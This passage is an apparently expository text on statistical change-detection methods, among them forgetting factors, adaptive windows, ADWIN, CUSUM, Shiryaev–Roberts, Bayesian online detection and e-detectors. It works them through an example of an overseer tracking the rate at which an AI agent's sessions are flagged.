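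Keriven and colleagues prove that the gap is proportional to the difference between a weighted average of the last B observations and a weighted average of all older ones. In this example, B is about 2,560. Most people find B easier to choose than a pair of forgetting factors, so the method lets the user pick B and calculates suitable factors from it.

In tests on simulated 100-dimensional data that changed 500 times, once every 2,000 samples, the method detected changes faster than Scan-B, a leading window-based method, but missed slightly more of them. At detecting the start of speech in background noise, it was again faster and missed slightly fewer. A threshold that adapted to the recent mean and spread of the gap did better than any fixed threshold. The changes in these tests were frequent and complex, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method would detect a single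 rate that doubles once a year.

### The cost of a wrong setting

Two experiments on the memories of AI agents show how much harm a poor choice can do. They concern an agent's memory of its environment rather than an overseer's model of the agent, but both require deciding how long old information stays useful.

*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save the results of earlier reasoning and score each saved item. In one common scheme, a success adds a point, a failure subtracts one, and the agent deletes the item when its score reaches zero. Old results never lose weight, so this is equivalent to λ = 1. Suppose an item has succeeded in 95% of 1,000 uses and has about 900 points. If its success rate then falls to 25%, it loses half a point per use on average and is deleted after another 1,800 uses. If the agent had multiplied the score by 0.99 at each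 use from the start, it would delete the item about 100 uses after the fall.

Forgetting does not help with smaller declines. If the success rate falls from 95% to 75%, successes still outnumber failures and the score keeps growing. Zhou and colleagues calculate that such an item has at least an 89% chance of never being deleted. The agent would have to compare the recent success rate with the earlier 95% to detect the decline.

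The second experiment tests a fixed half-life. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, give an agent facts that later change without notice. The agent can recheck a fact, but each check uses an action it could have used for its task. One policy schedules checks using published half-lives for each type of fact. Their proposed method, also called ERRAND, estimates how likely each fact is to be out of date and checks it only when the answer is worth an action. The table gives the share of relevant steps on which the agent succeeded.

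| Policy | Slowest drift | Five times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published half-lives | 68.3% | 58.2% | 46.7% |
| Check the most doubtful fact whenever allowed | 66.0% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| ERRAND | 69.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% |
| ERRAND, given the true drift rate | 71.7% | 70.6% | 70.4% |

The half-life policy was competitive while its assumptions were roughly right, but it lost more than 21 percentage points as drift sped up, while ERRAND lost about two. Part of that difference comes from ERRAND's more careful choice of which facts to check. The half-lives here also determine when the agent checks a fact, whereas a forgetting factor determines how much an observation counts. Even so, the result gives an overseer good reason to test a borrowed half-life against the drift in its own records. A rough estimate of that drift may be enough, since knowing the exact rate improved ERRAND's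 result by less than three points.

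## How does a window of recent observations work, and how long should it be?

A window gives equal weight to the latest W observations and none to older ones, whereas a forgetting factor always leaves old observations a little weight. The estimated flag rate is therefore the number of flags in the last W sessions divided by W. With each new session, the overseer adds the newest score and removes the oldest, so it has to store W scores rather than one running number.

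Choosing W involves the same trade-off between noise and lag as choosing λ. *Parameter Estimation in Abruptly Changing Dynamic Environments* (Hammer and Yazidi, 2019) calls it a tuning problem.

### The best length under steady drift

Suppose the true flag rate rises by c per session. The sessions in the window are (W − 1)/2 sessions old on average, so the window's average is about cW/2 below the current rate. Sampling noise adds a variance of σ²/W, where σ² is the variance of a single score. The expected squared error is therefore

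c²W²/4 + σ²/W.

The first term grows with W and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when c²W/2 = σ²/W², which gives

W = (2σ²/c²)^(1/3).

If the rate rises from 1% to 2% over 10,000 sessions, c is 0.000001 and σ² is about 0.0099, so the best window is about 2,700 sessions. The estimate then lags by 0.14 percentage points and has a standard error of 0.19 points, for a typical total error of 0.23 points. If retries make flags come in groups of four, the noise variance is four times larger and the best window grows to about 4,300 sessions.

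A rough guess at the slope is usually good enough. A window half as long as the best one raises the typical error from 0.23 to 0.28 points, and one twice as long raises it to 0.30. The overseer would have to misjudge the slope by a factor of nearly three to get the window length W wrong by a factor of two.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) derives a similar rule without assuming a steady slope. If the average score can move by up to Δ in either direction between observations, the best window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), the same power as in the ramp formula. The error is then proportional to Δ^(1/3), and no method can improve on that power. The rule leaves out the constants, which matter for rare events. Without them, it gives a window of 10,000 sessions for the ramp above, nearly four times too many, because a score that is almost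 always 0 has much less noise than the rule allows for.

### Windows and forgetting factors compared

A window and a forgetting factor can be equally good on a ramp. Two properties determine the error there: the variance of the estimate and the average age of the data, which sets the lag. The weighted average has a variance of σ²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ), so a window has the same variance if

W = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

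The average age of the data in the weighted average is the sum of k(1 − λ)λᵏ over all ages k, which equals λ/(1 − λ). In the window it is (W − 1)/2. Substituting the value of W above gives

(W − 1)/2 = ½ × 2λ/(1 − λ) = λ/(1 − λ),

so the ages match too. With λ = 0.999 and W = 1,999, both averages use data that are 999 sessions old on average, and on a ramp they have exactly the same expected squared error. Hammer and Yazidi find it intuitively more reasonable to give recent data more weight than to weight a whole window equally. On a ramp, at least, that intuition is wrong.

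The two methods differ after a sudden change. The table shows how much of each estimate still comes from before the change.

| Sessions since the change | Window of 1,999 | Forgetting factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 37% |
| 1,600 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,999 | 0% | 13.5% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 5% |

The weighted average with a forgetting factor adjusts faster at first, and the window overtakes it after about 1,600 sessions. Over the whole recovery, the total squared error due to old data is a quarter lower with the weighted average. But W sessions after a release, the window contains no data from before it, so an overseer who wants an estimate based only on newer data can have one on a known date.

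The sharp cutoff can also make the estimate fall when nothing has happened to the agent. If one user's retries produce five flags in a row, the window's estimate rises by 0.25 points, stays there for about 2,000 sessions, and then falls by 0.25 points as those flags leave the window.

The best window for sudden changes can be much longer than the best one for a ramp. Suppose the rate jumps by δ once every D sessions. The squared error from old data adds up to about δ²W/3 after each jump, or δ²W/(3D) per session on average. Adding the noise σ²/W and minimizing the total gives W = √(3Dσ²)/δ. For a jump of 1 percentage point every 420,000 sessions, the best window is about 11,000 sessions, four times the best length for the ramp. The resulting mean squared error is about 15% higher than with the best forgetting factor.

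### ADWIN

An overseer who doesn't know which kind of drift to expect can let the data set the length. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced the best-known method, ADWIN, so that users would not have to guess how fast their data change. At each new observation, the method works as follows:

1. Add the new score to the window.
2. Split the window at every possible point into an older part with n₁ scores and a newer part with n₂, and compare their averages.
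3. If the averages differ by at least a bound ε for any split, drop the older part.
4. Repeat the comparison on what remains until no split exceeds the bound.

The window grows as long as nothing seems to change and shrinks when something does. Each cut can also serve as an alarm. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, use the bound

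ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n₁)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n₂)),

where δ is a small probability that the user chooses. The original bound combines the two sizes slightly differently. Each square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. If the two averages differ by more than both allowances together, chance is an unlikely explanation.

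Bifet and Gavaldà gave bounds on the rates of false cuts and missed changes, but Komiyama and colleagues point out that the proof treats the window's length as fixed, although it depends on the random data. They fix this by making the allowances hold for every possible stretch of the record at once. If the record will hold T observations, setting δ to 1/T³ is strict enough for this, and the chance of even one false cut is then at most 2/T when nothing changes. A rolling test that repeatedly applies an ordinary 5% threshold doesn't limit the chance of a false cut in this way.

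They also bound the total estimation error, the sum of the gaps between the window's average and the true rate. With M sudden changes, this error grows roughly in proportion to √(MT), whatever the size of the changes, because a change too small for ADWIN to detect is also too small to distort the average much. If the rate instead drifts by at most b per observation, the window tends to grow to around b^(−2/3) observations, the same power as before, even though ADWIN isn't given b.

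These guarantees can make ADWIN miss changes in rare flags. Suppose the overseer plans for a million sessions and the flag rate rises from 1% to 2% after 420,000 of them. With δ = 1/T³, the bound is still 1.3 percentage points at the end of the record, more than the 1-point change, so ADWIN would probably never cut the window. Accepting a 5% chance of a false cut would not fix this. The same setting works much better for common events. If users accepted 60% of an agent's edits and the share fell to 50% after 10,000 sessions, ADWIN would cut the window about 7,000 sessions later.

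The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25, while a 1% flag rate has a variance of only 0.0099. Han and colleagues use a bound that includes the measured variance, which would let the comparison detect the rise to 2% after about 47,000 sessions. An overseer tracking rare events should therefore check which bound a software package uses. Testing the code on simulated changes is also worthwhile, since a programming error can prevent the alarm from ever going off.

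### Lengthening the window until it disagrees

ADWIN tests whether two parts of a window differ. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, test whether a longer window would give a worse answer than a shorter one. Their procedure, which they summarize as "expansion until proven guilty", prefers the longer window, because it has less noise, unless its answer looks significantly worse on recent data.

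For an average, the test compares each candidate window's average with the average of every shorter window. A window passes if each difference is within a set tolerance, and the overseer uses the longest window that passes. The tolerance for each comparison is proportional to the shorter window's sampling noise, so it is inversely proportional to the square root of that window's length. In effect, the window grows until the bias from old data would exceed the noise that the extra data remove.

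Suppose the flag rate rose from 1% to 2% exactly 4,000 sessions ago, and the overseer tries windows of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 sessions. On average, the first three give 2%, the fourth gives 1.5% and the last gives 1.25%. The standard error of the 4,000-session average is 0.22 points. If the tolerance is two standard errors, or 0.44 points, the 8,000-session window fails because it differs from the 4,000-session average by 0.5 points, and the overseer correctly uses 4,000 sessions. If the tolerance is three standard errors, or 0.66 points, the 8,000-session window passes and the estimate is 0.5 points too low. The overseer therefore has to choose a tolerance instead of choosing W directly.

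Huang and Wang measure the difficulty of a stream by how many nearly constant segments it contains. A segment is nearly constant if the true average moves within it by no more than the sampling noise in the segment's observed average. They prove that the method's total excess loss is roughly proportional to the number of segments, and that no method can do much better. Harmless movement does not add to the count. For example, suppose the true average moves by 0.001 at each of a million steps, and each score has a noise of 1. If the average reverses direction at every step, the whole stream is one segment. If it reverses only every 100 steps, there are on the order of 10,000 segments, even though the total distance moved is the same.

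The method was also tested on staffing decisions based on emergency department visits in New York City. Decisions that used data from more than six months back cost twice as much as those that used only the previous week, and the adaptive window cut costs by between 3% and 64% compared with alternatives.

Han and colleagues use a closely related method. For each window, it estimates the noise from the measured variance. It estimates the bias from how much the window disagrees with shorter ones, after subtracting the disagreement that noise could explain. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of the two estimates. With high probability, the error is at most three times the smallest sum of bias and estimated noise for any window.

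Their experiments show how much the choice of window matters. One estimated the weekly share of machine-learning papers that mention deep learning, which drifted slowly. The other predicted apartment prices in Dubai from month to month, which changed more abruptly. Each method used its window to select among competing estimates or models, and the table gives the mean squared error of the ones it selected.

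| Window | Deep-learning share (× 1,000) | Apartment prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The best window for the papers, 64 weeks, was one of the worst lengths for the apartments. The adaptive method did reasonably well on both, but a fixed window of 16 periods did just as well. The practical reason to adapt is that nobody could have known in advance that 16 was a good choice. The experiments dropped one term of the noise estimate, so they did not test the exact procedure that the proof covers.

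Searching every possible window takes a lot of computation. Huang and Wang reduce the computation by trying only window lengths that double each time and by permanently discarding data older than the last window they selected. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelet denoising instead of an explicit window. This method breaks a series into changes at different time scales and removes those small enough to be noise, and it still achieves optimal error rates.

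### Recurring drift

Discarding old data permanently is a mistake if the old behavior comes back. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 sessions a day, and the checker flags 0.8% of them on weekdays and 1.5% on weekends, when people use the agent for different tasks. The estimate from a one-day window nearly doubles every Saturday and falls again every Monday. A seven-day window always contains five weekdays and two weekend days, so it gives 1% on average whichever day it ends. The estimate from a ten-day window varies only between 0.94% and 1.08%.

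A seven-day window clearly handles a weekly cycle better than a forgetting factor does. An average weighted by a forgetting factor, with the same variance as the window, would still swing between about 0.88% and 1.15% because it always gives the most recent days more weight. The overseer should define the window in days rather than sessions, because a fixed number of sessions will cover less than a week as traffic grows.

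A better statistical test can't make up for a memory that is too short. Peng (2026), in *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits*, proves this for algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with changing payoffs. In the proof, one option is better on average over a cycle of length P but worse during part of it. Suppose an algorithm's decisions depend only on the last ℓ observations, where ℓ is less than P/2. If it reliably switches within ℓ observations when another option becomes truly better, it must also switch wrongly, with at least the same probability, during the bad part of the cycle, because the last ℓ observations look the same in both cases. Avoiding this requires a memory of at least P/2, which slows the response to real changes.

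For the agent, the equivalent problem is that a window of up to two days can consist entirely of weekend sessions. The overseer then can't tell whether the agent has changed or the difference is due to the weekend. A seven-day window avoids this confusion, but it takes three and a half days to reflect half of a real jump.

Peng also replayed a large set of movie ratings in which the best choice varied over time but stayed the same on average, so every switch was a mistake. A method with a long enough window made no false switches in 30 runs. Three faster detectors, one based on the adaptive windows of Komiyama and colleagues, had false-switch rates of 90% to 100%. An adaptive window can treat each phase of a cycle as a new change, and so keep discarding data that will soon be useful again.

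If the length of the cycle is unknown, Peng suggests running several windows, each twice as long as the last, and using the shortest one that gives the same verdict as a long reference window. This works only if the reference window covers the whole cycle, so the overseer still needs an upper limit on the cycle's length. The overseer should also check that the records contain a cycle before designing around one.

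If there is a stable weekly cycle, comparing each weekend with earlier weekends can work better than averaging over the whole cycle. Suppose the weekend flag rate doubles from 1.5% to 3%. A typical weekend then has 60 flags instead of 30, which is about 5.5 standard deviations above normal for a weekend. In a seven-day window, the same 30 extra flags raise the count from 70 to 100, only about 3.6 standard deviations. However, a weekend baseline collects just 2,000 sessions a week, so it needs data from several weeks back. Han and colleagues leave open how a method could find such patterns automatically and decide which older data to reuse.

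## How do change-point methods decide that old observations no longer apply?

A change-point method keeps every observation since the last detected change at full weight and drops the earlier ones, so its estimate becomes more precise the longer the system stays stable. Forgetting factors and fixed windows instead discard old observations at a set pace, whether or not the system has changed. With a change-point method, the overseer has to choose how much evidence of a change to require before dropping old observations.

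ADWIN works this way too, but its usual test is too insensitive for rare flags. Most of the methods below measure evidence of change with a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if the system has changed divided by its probability if it has not. For a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 2%, a flagged session has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.01 = 2, and an unflagged one has a ratio of 0.98/0.99, or about 0.990. If sessions are independent, multiplying their ratios gives the combined evidence. Adding the logarithms of the ratios is equivalent and easier by hand.

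### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. For the running example, the sum starts at zero and changes after each session:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ).

Here ℓₜ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A flagged session adds ln 2 = 0.693, and an unflagged one subtracts about 0.01015. The sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot build up a deficit for later flags to overcome. The overseer raises an alarm when the sum reaches 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. This threshold guarantees an average run length of at least a million sessions.

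The table traces a short stream with three flags.

| Sessions | Result | Sum at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | All pass | 0 |
| 31 | Flagged | 0.693 |
| 32–61 | All pass | 0.389 |
| 62 | Flagged | 1.082 |
| 63–102 | All pass | 0.676 |
| 103 | Flagged | 1.369 |
| 104–253 | All pass | 0 |

Three flags in 73 sessions is about four times the normal rate, but the sum gets only a tenth of the way to the alarm threshold of 13.8 and is back at zero by session 238. About 68 passes cancel one flag, so the sum tends to rise when the true flag rate is above 1.44% and fall when it is below. At a rate of 2%, the sum gains about 0.0039 per session on average and reaches the threshold after about 3,300 sessions.

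The sum also indicates when the change happened. W equals the largest total of any stretch of sessions ending now, or zero if every such total is negative. The stretch with the largest total begins just after W was last zero. If an alarm goes off, that is the most likely starting point of the change, and the overseer can drop the sessions before it.

The guarantee of a million sessions is very conservative. If sessions are independent and the normal rate is exactly 1%, the average run length at a threshold of 13.8 is about 400 million sessions. Lowering the threshold to 7.8 would reduce that to about a million and cut the delay to 1,800 sessions. But the overseer has to estimate the normal rate, and an estimate from 10,000 sessions is typically off by 0.1 percentage points. If the true normal rate is 1.1%, the average run length is about 220,000 sessions at the lower threshold and about 20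 million at 13.8.

When the rates before and after the change are known and observations are independent, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay, in Lorden's sense, for its average run length. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, trace this result to a 1986 proof. When they wrote, nobody had found a rule that is exactly optimal in general for a less pessimistic measure, which averages the delay over possible histories before the change instead of assuming the least favorable one. *Many Steps into One* applies CUSUM to 0/1 scores to decide when an AI agent should stop reusing a stored piece of reasoning.

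CUSUM is optimal only if the new rate is the one the overseer planned for. If the rate rises to only 1.3%, the sum still tends to fall, so an alarm requires a chance run of flags, which takes about 200,000 sessions on average. A CUSUM designed for 1.3% would need about 31,000 sessions with the same guarantee against false alarms.

### Shiryaev–Roberts

CUSUM uses only the most likely starting point. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, developed independently by two statisticians in the 1960s, adds up the evidence for every possible starting point. Its statistic begins at R₀ = 0 and follows

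Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁)Λₜ,

where Λₜ is the likelihood ratio itself, not its logarithm. The 1 adds a new candidate, a change that took effect with the current session. Multiplying by Λₜ updates the evidence for all the candidates at once. During a long run of passes, R levels off at 98. One flag then raises it to (1 + 98) × 2 = 198, and an overseer who wants an average run length of at least a million sets the alarm at R = 1,000,000.

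A threshold of a million makes the average run length at least a million sessions. If nothing has changed, Λₜ is 1 on average, so R grows by an average of one per session. The expected value of R at a false alarm therefore equals the expected number of sessions so far, and R is at least a million at that point. The same argument covers CUSUM, because the evidence for the best starting point can't exceed the total for all of them.

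The bound is much tighter for Shiryaev–Roberts. In this example, the procedure's true average run length is about 1.3 million sessions, and it takes about 2,000 sessions to detect the rise to 2%. When their thresholds are set to give equal average run lengths, the two procedures perform almost equally well. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay when an overseer restarts it after every false alarm and the change comes long after monitoring begins, conditions that fit many monitoring programs well.

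The procedure is also the limiting case of a Bayesian rule. Suppose a change is equally likely to occur at every session, with a small probability p. Dividing each likelihood ratio by 1 − p gives a slightly modified R, and the probability that the change has already happened is

R/(R + 1/p).

If changes come about once every 420,000 sessions, an R of a million corresponds to a probability of about 70%. An overseer who thinks changes are rarer than that should be less convinced by the same alarm.

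### When the new rate is unknown

An overseer rarely knows what the new flag rate will be. The generalized likelihood ratio handles this by trying every possible new rate as well as every possible starting point, and using whichever pair fits best. Suppose the normal rate is p₀ and the overseer considers the last m sessions, of which a fraction q were flagged. The best-fitting new rate is then q, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is m × kl(q, p₀), where

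kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For 1,000 sessions with 20 flags, this comes to 1,000 × 0.0039 = 3.9. To look for increases only, the overseer ignores stretches in which q is below p₀. The threshold has to be higher than for a single known rate, because searching over more possibilities makes a large value more likely to occur by chance.

A direct search becomes slower as the record grows, since every past session is a possible starting point. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Ward, Romano and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do the exact search while storing few candidates. When the program is looking for an increase, it can compare two candidate starting points. If the flag rate since the later one is no higher than the rate between the two, the later one can never again be the best candidate, so the program can delete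 it. About log T candidates typically remain after T sessions, or around 14 after a million. Reusing earlier calculations also kept the average computing time per observation constant in the paper's tests. The same deletions are correct for 0/1 scores, counts and normally distributed measurements.

The normal rate may be unknown too. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, split the record of n sessions at every possible point s and compare each part with the overall average:

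s × kl(q₁, q) + (n − s) × kl(q₂, q).

Here q₁ and q₂ are the flag rates before and after the split, and q is the rate over the whole record. The detector raises an alarm when the largest of these values reaches a threshold. Besson and colleagues recommend ln(n^(3/2)/δ), where δ is the accepted probability of ever raising a false alarm.

With δ = 5%, this method detects a rise from 1% to 2% after about 5,800 sessions if the record already holds 420,000 sessions at the old rate. If the record holds only 10,000, detection takes about 11,000 sessions because the old rate is uncertain. These delays use the recommended threshold, which comes from simulations. Besson and colleagues prove the false-alarm guarantee for a larger threshold, which would raise the delay with the longer record to about 17,000 sessions.

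Even so, the test is far more sensitive to this change than the Hoeffding version of ADWIN. Besson and colleagues note that kl(x, y) is always at least 2(x − y)², the quantity used in Hoeffding's inequality. For a change between 1% and 2%, 2(x − y)² is 0.0002 per session, about a twentieth of the 0.0039 that kl gives.

After an alarm, the algorithm deletes the whole record and starts counting from zero. This discards the sessions between the change and the alarm, which are the best evidence about the new flag rate. An overseer who needs an estimate quickly would do better to keep the sessions after the most likely start of the change. But the first estimate will tend to be too high, because those sessions stood out partly for their high flag rate.

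### Bayesian online change-point detection

All these methods drop old data in one step, after an alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead keep a probability for every possible number of sessions since the last change, which they call the run length. Each run length r gives its own estimate of the flag rate, based only on the last r sessions:

p̂ᵣ = (a + kᵣ)/(a + b + r),

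where kᵣ is the number of flags in those sessions, and a and b are starting counts that describe a plausible rate before any data arrive.

The method also needs an assumed change frequency H, the probability that a change happens at any given session. Let w(r) be the current weight of run length r, and let πᵣ be the probability that its estimate gave to the new score. That is p̂ᵣ for a flag and 1 − p̂ᵣ for a pass. Each new session updates the weights as follows:

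1. If no change happens, the run grows by one: new w(r + 1) = w(r) × πᵣ × (1 − H).
2. If a change happens, the run length returns to zero: new w(0) = H × Σ w(r) × πᵣ, summed over all r.
3. Dividing every weight by their total gives the probability P(r) of each run length.
4. The estimated flag rate is Σ P(r) × p̂ᵣ.

The method updates the probability of each possible run length (the time since the last change) according to how well it predicts the new scores. Ignoring the starting counts, a session from k steps ago contributes about P(r)/r to the estimate for each run length r that is at least k, where P(r) is the probability of that run length. An old session therefore loses weight as the probability that it still applies falls, whereas a forgetting factor reduces its weight according to age alone.

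Suppose the flag rate rises from 1% to 2% after 10,000 sessions, and the overseer assumes one change every 420,000 sessions. If the starting counts are 1 flag and 99 passes, and flags arrive at exactly the expected rate, the results are approximately as follows.

| Sessions since the change | Probability of a change | Estimated rate | Plain average of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 1.2% | 1.17% |
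| 3,000 | 40% | 1.5% | 1.23% |
| 4,000 | 80% | 1.9% | 1.29% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 2.0% | 1.33% |

For the first 2,000 sessions, the estimate hardly differs from the plain average. It then moves most of the way to the new rate within another 2,000. If the overseer had assumed a change every 10,000 sessions, the method would have responded about 2,000 sessions sooner, but it would also have given more weight to short, noisy stretches in stable periods. H was wrong by a factor of 42 in one of the two cases, so the method works fairly well with a rough guess. Each additional session multiplies the odds, so relatively few sessions can make up for a poor starting assumption.

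Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from a well, on stock returns, and on the dates of coal-mining explosions that killed ten or more people between 1851 and 1962. Of the three, the explosions are most like rare flags. Their plots show plausible changes, but they didn't measure false alarms or delays in detection. A 95% probability of a change is only as reliable as the model behind it, including its assumptions about how often changes occur and that sessions are independent.

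The method also assumes that the rate after a change is unrelated to the rate before it, so when a weekday pattern returns on Monday, the method has to relearn it from the starting counts. Computing time is also a concern because the number of run lengths grows with the record. Adams and MacKay suggest deleting the longest run lengths once their total probability falls below about one in 10,000. This typically leaves about as many run lengths as there are sessions between changes on average, which is still a lot if changes average 420,000 sessions apart. Updating once per 100 sessions, with the count of flags as the score, would make the computation manageable.

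### E-processes

The guarantees so far require the overseer to know a good deal about how the scores behave. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against "no change" that can work with much less knowledge. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it in terms of betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, buys a bet whose expected payoff is no more than its price if nothing has changed. The gambler reinvests everything each time and can't go into debt. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence that the system has changed.

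In the running example, the bet can pay 2 for each unit staked if the session is flagged and 98/99 if it is not. These payoffs are the likelihood ratios again, and they give the fastest long-run growth if the new flag rate is 2%. The expected payoff is 1 at a flag rate of 1% and less than 1 at any lower rate.

The gambler's expected fortune is at most one unit whenever the overseer chooses to stop, even if that choice depends on the data, so the probability that the fortune ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. An ordinary significance test doesn't limit false alarms in this way for an overseer who checks it every day, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of over 2,000 psychologists admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

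The bets require only that, when the system is normal, the probability of a flag in the next session is never above 1% given everything seen so far, so the sessions don't have to be independent. The same bet works for a score from 0 to 1, such as a suspicion score that a checker gives each session. If the payoff for a score x is 1 + 1.01(x − 0.01), its expected value is at most 1 whenever the expected score is at most 0.01, whatever the distribution of scores.

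The overseer can also choose a different bet for each session, as long as it chooses before seeing the score. It could use one bet for browsing sessions, where the normal flag rate is 3%, and another for coding sessions, where it is 0.5%. The evidence then stays valid if users start browsing more, even though the overall flag rate rises.

Retries break the requirement because, after one flagged attempt, the next attempt at the same task has much more than a 1% chance of being flagged. If flags come in groups of four, the average run length of the CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8 falls from about 400 million sessions to about 45,000, well below the supposed minimum of a million. The overseer could treat all attempts at a task as one observation, with a new baseline rate for flagged tasks.

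### From e-processes to e-detectors

A single e-process is a poor detector of late changes. After 10,000 normal sessions, the gambler in the example has typically lost almost everything, and would need about 8,000 sessions at a 2% flag rate to get back to one unit. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every observation. The sum of the e-processes' values gives a version of Shiryaev–Roberts and the largest value gives a version of CUSUM, both of which are e-detectors.

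The alarm rule is M ≥ 1/α, where M is the value of the e-detector and 1/α is the average run length the overseer wants. Each session brings in one new gambler with one unit, so T gamblers have put in T units by session T. Since no gambler gains on average while the system is normal, the expected total is at most the expected number of sessions. If T is the time of a false alarm, then

1/α ≤ E[M at time T] ≤ E[T].

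The average run length is therefore at least 1/α. To use this bound, the overseer does not need to simulate normal behavior or have a large archive of past sessions, but does need a justified upper limit on the normal flag rate. Shin and colleagues recommend using the sum rather than the maximum with this threshold, because the sum always raises the alarm at least as early.

They also show that the average of several e-detectors is an e-detector, which gives the overseer another way to handle an unknown new rate. The overseer could average three versions designed for flag rates of 1.3%, 2% and 4%. If the rate rises to 2%, the average reaches the threshold no later than the 2% version reaches three times the threshold. This delays detection by at most about 280 sessions compared with using the 2% version alone, which is small given how much faster the average detects a change to 1.3% or 4%.

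Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that normal performance meant an average difference of −1 or worse and that no difference exceeded 80 points. They set the detector to average at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, and it found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. This is one example chosen in hindsight, but it shows that the method can be useful without a detailed model of the scores.

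Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, drop the requirement to know the normal rate. They run a separate e-detector for every possible constant rate and use the smallest value. An alarm then means that no constant rate fits the record. The detector needs enough data from before the change, since a system that changed before the first observation looks the same as one that has always behaved that way. They also give a version for 0/1 scores in which each score depends on the last. It can detect a change in how flags cluster even if the overall rate stays the same.

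### Limiting the chance of a false alarm

A rule can have a long average run length and still carry a high risk of early false alarms. Consider one that ignores the data, raises an alarm at the first session with a probability of 50%, and otherwise waits for two million sessions. Its average run length is a million. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that e-detectors avoid this problem. If the threshold is b, the probability of a false alarm in the first t sessions is at most t/b, so a threshold of a million limits it to 1% in the first 10,000 sessions.

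When the overseer decides how long to monitor as the data come in, the probability of a false alarm is at most the expected number of sessions monitored, divided by b. Ramdas also proves the converse, that every alarm rule with this guarantee is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold. An overseer who wants the guarantee therefore loses nothing by considering only e-detectors.

Some overseers may want to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, for example because an alarm takes the system offline. Shin and colleagues do this by giving later gamblers less starting money, so that the starting amounts add up to at most one unit. The rule M ≥ 1/α then keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α over an unlimited period. But later gamblers need more evidence to reach the threshold, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. In the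 running example, a change that comes ten times later takes about 600 more sessions to detect. Saha and Ramdas find the same logarithmic growth in delay when the normal rate is unknown.

### Which changes are detectable

Some changes cannot be reliably detected by any method. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the exact condition for reliable detection when observations are independent. The overseer first has to specify which behaviors count as normal and which changes matter. Each change that matters must make some event, defined on a fixed number of observations, more likely than it could be under any normal behavior. A countable list of such events must cover all the changes that matter.

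For a rise from 1% to 2%, the event can be a flag in one session if normal rates never exceed 1%. If the overseer accepts any rate up to 2% as normal, no such event exists, because the new behavior also counts as normal.

Other changes can be detected only over a longer stretch of sessions. Suppose a normal system has a flag rate of either 1% or 3%, and the overseer wants to detect a change to 2%. One session can't reveal this change, because a flag is most likely at 3% and a pass is most likely at 1%. But 10,000 sessions will almost certainly produce between 150 and 250 flags if the rate is 2%, and are very unlikely to do so if it is 1% or 3%.

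When the condition holds, a single e-detector can detect every change on the list, with a delay that grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. If it fails, no rule can do this and also keep the probability of a false alarm in the first t sessions below t/b. This impossibility does not follow from a guarantee on the average run length alone. Ramdas constructs a case in which evidence of the change cannot accumulate, yet a rule meets any chosen average run length with a delay of at most two observations, which it can do only by concentrating its false alarms early.

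### Where to cut the record

The exact time of the change is still uncertain after an alarm. In the running example, the most likely starting point can easily be off by a few hundred sessions, because 300 sessions contain only about six flags at the new rate and three at the old one. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) gives a method for constructing a set of possible change times that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The method works with any detector and needs no assumptions about the new behavior. In simulations, the sets were of reasonable size and contained the true time slightly more often than required.

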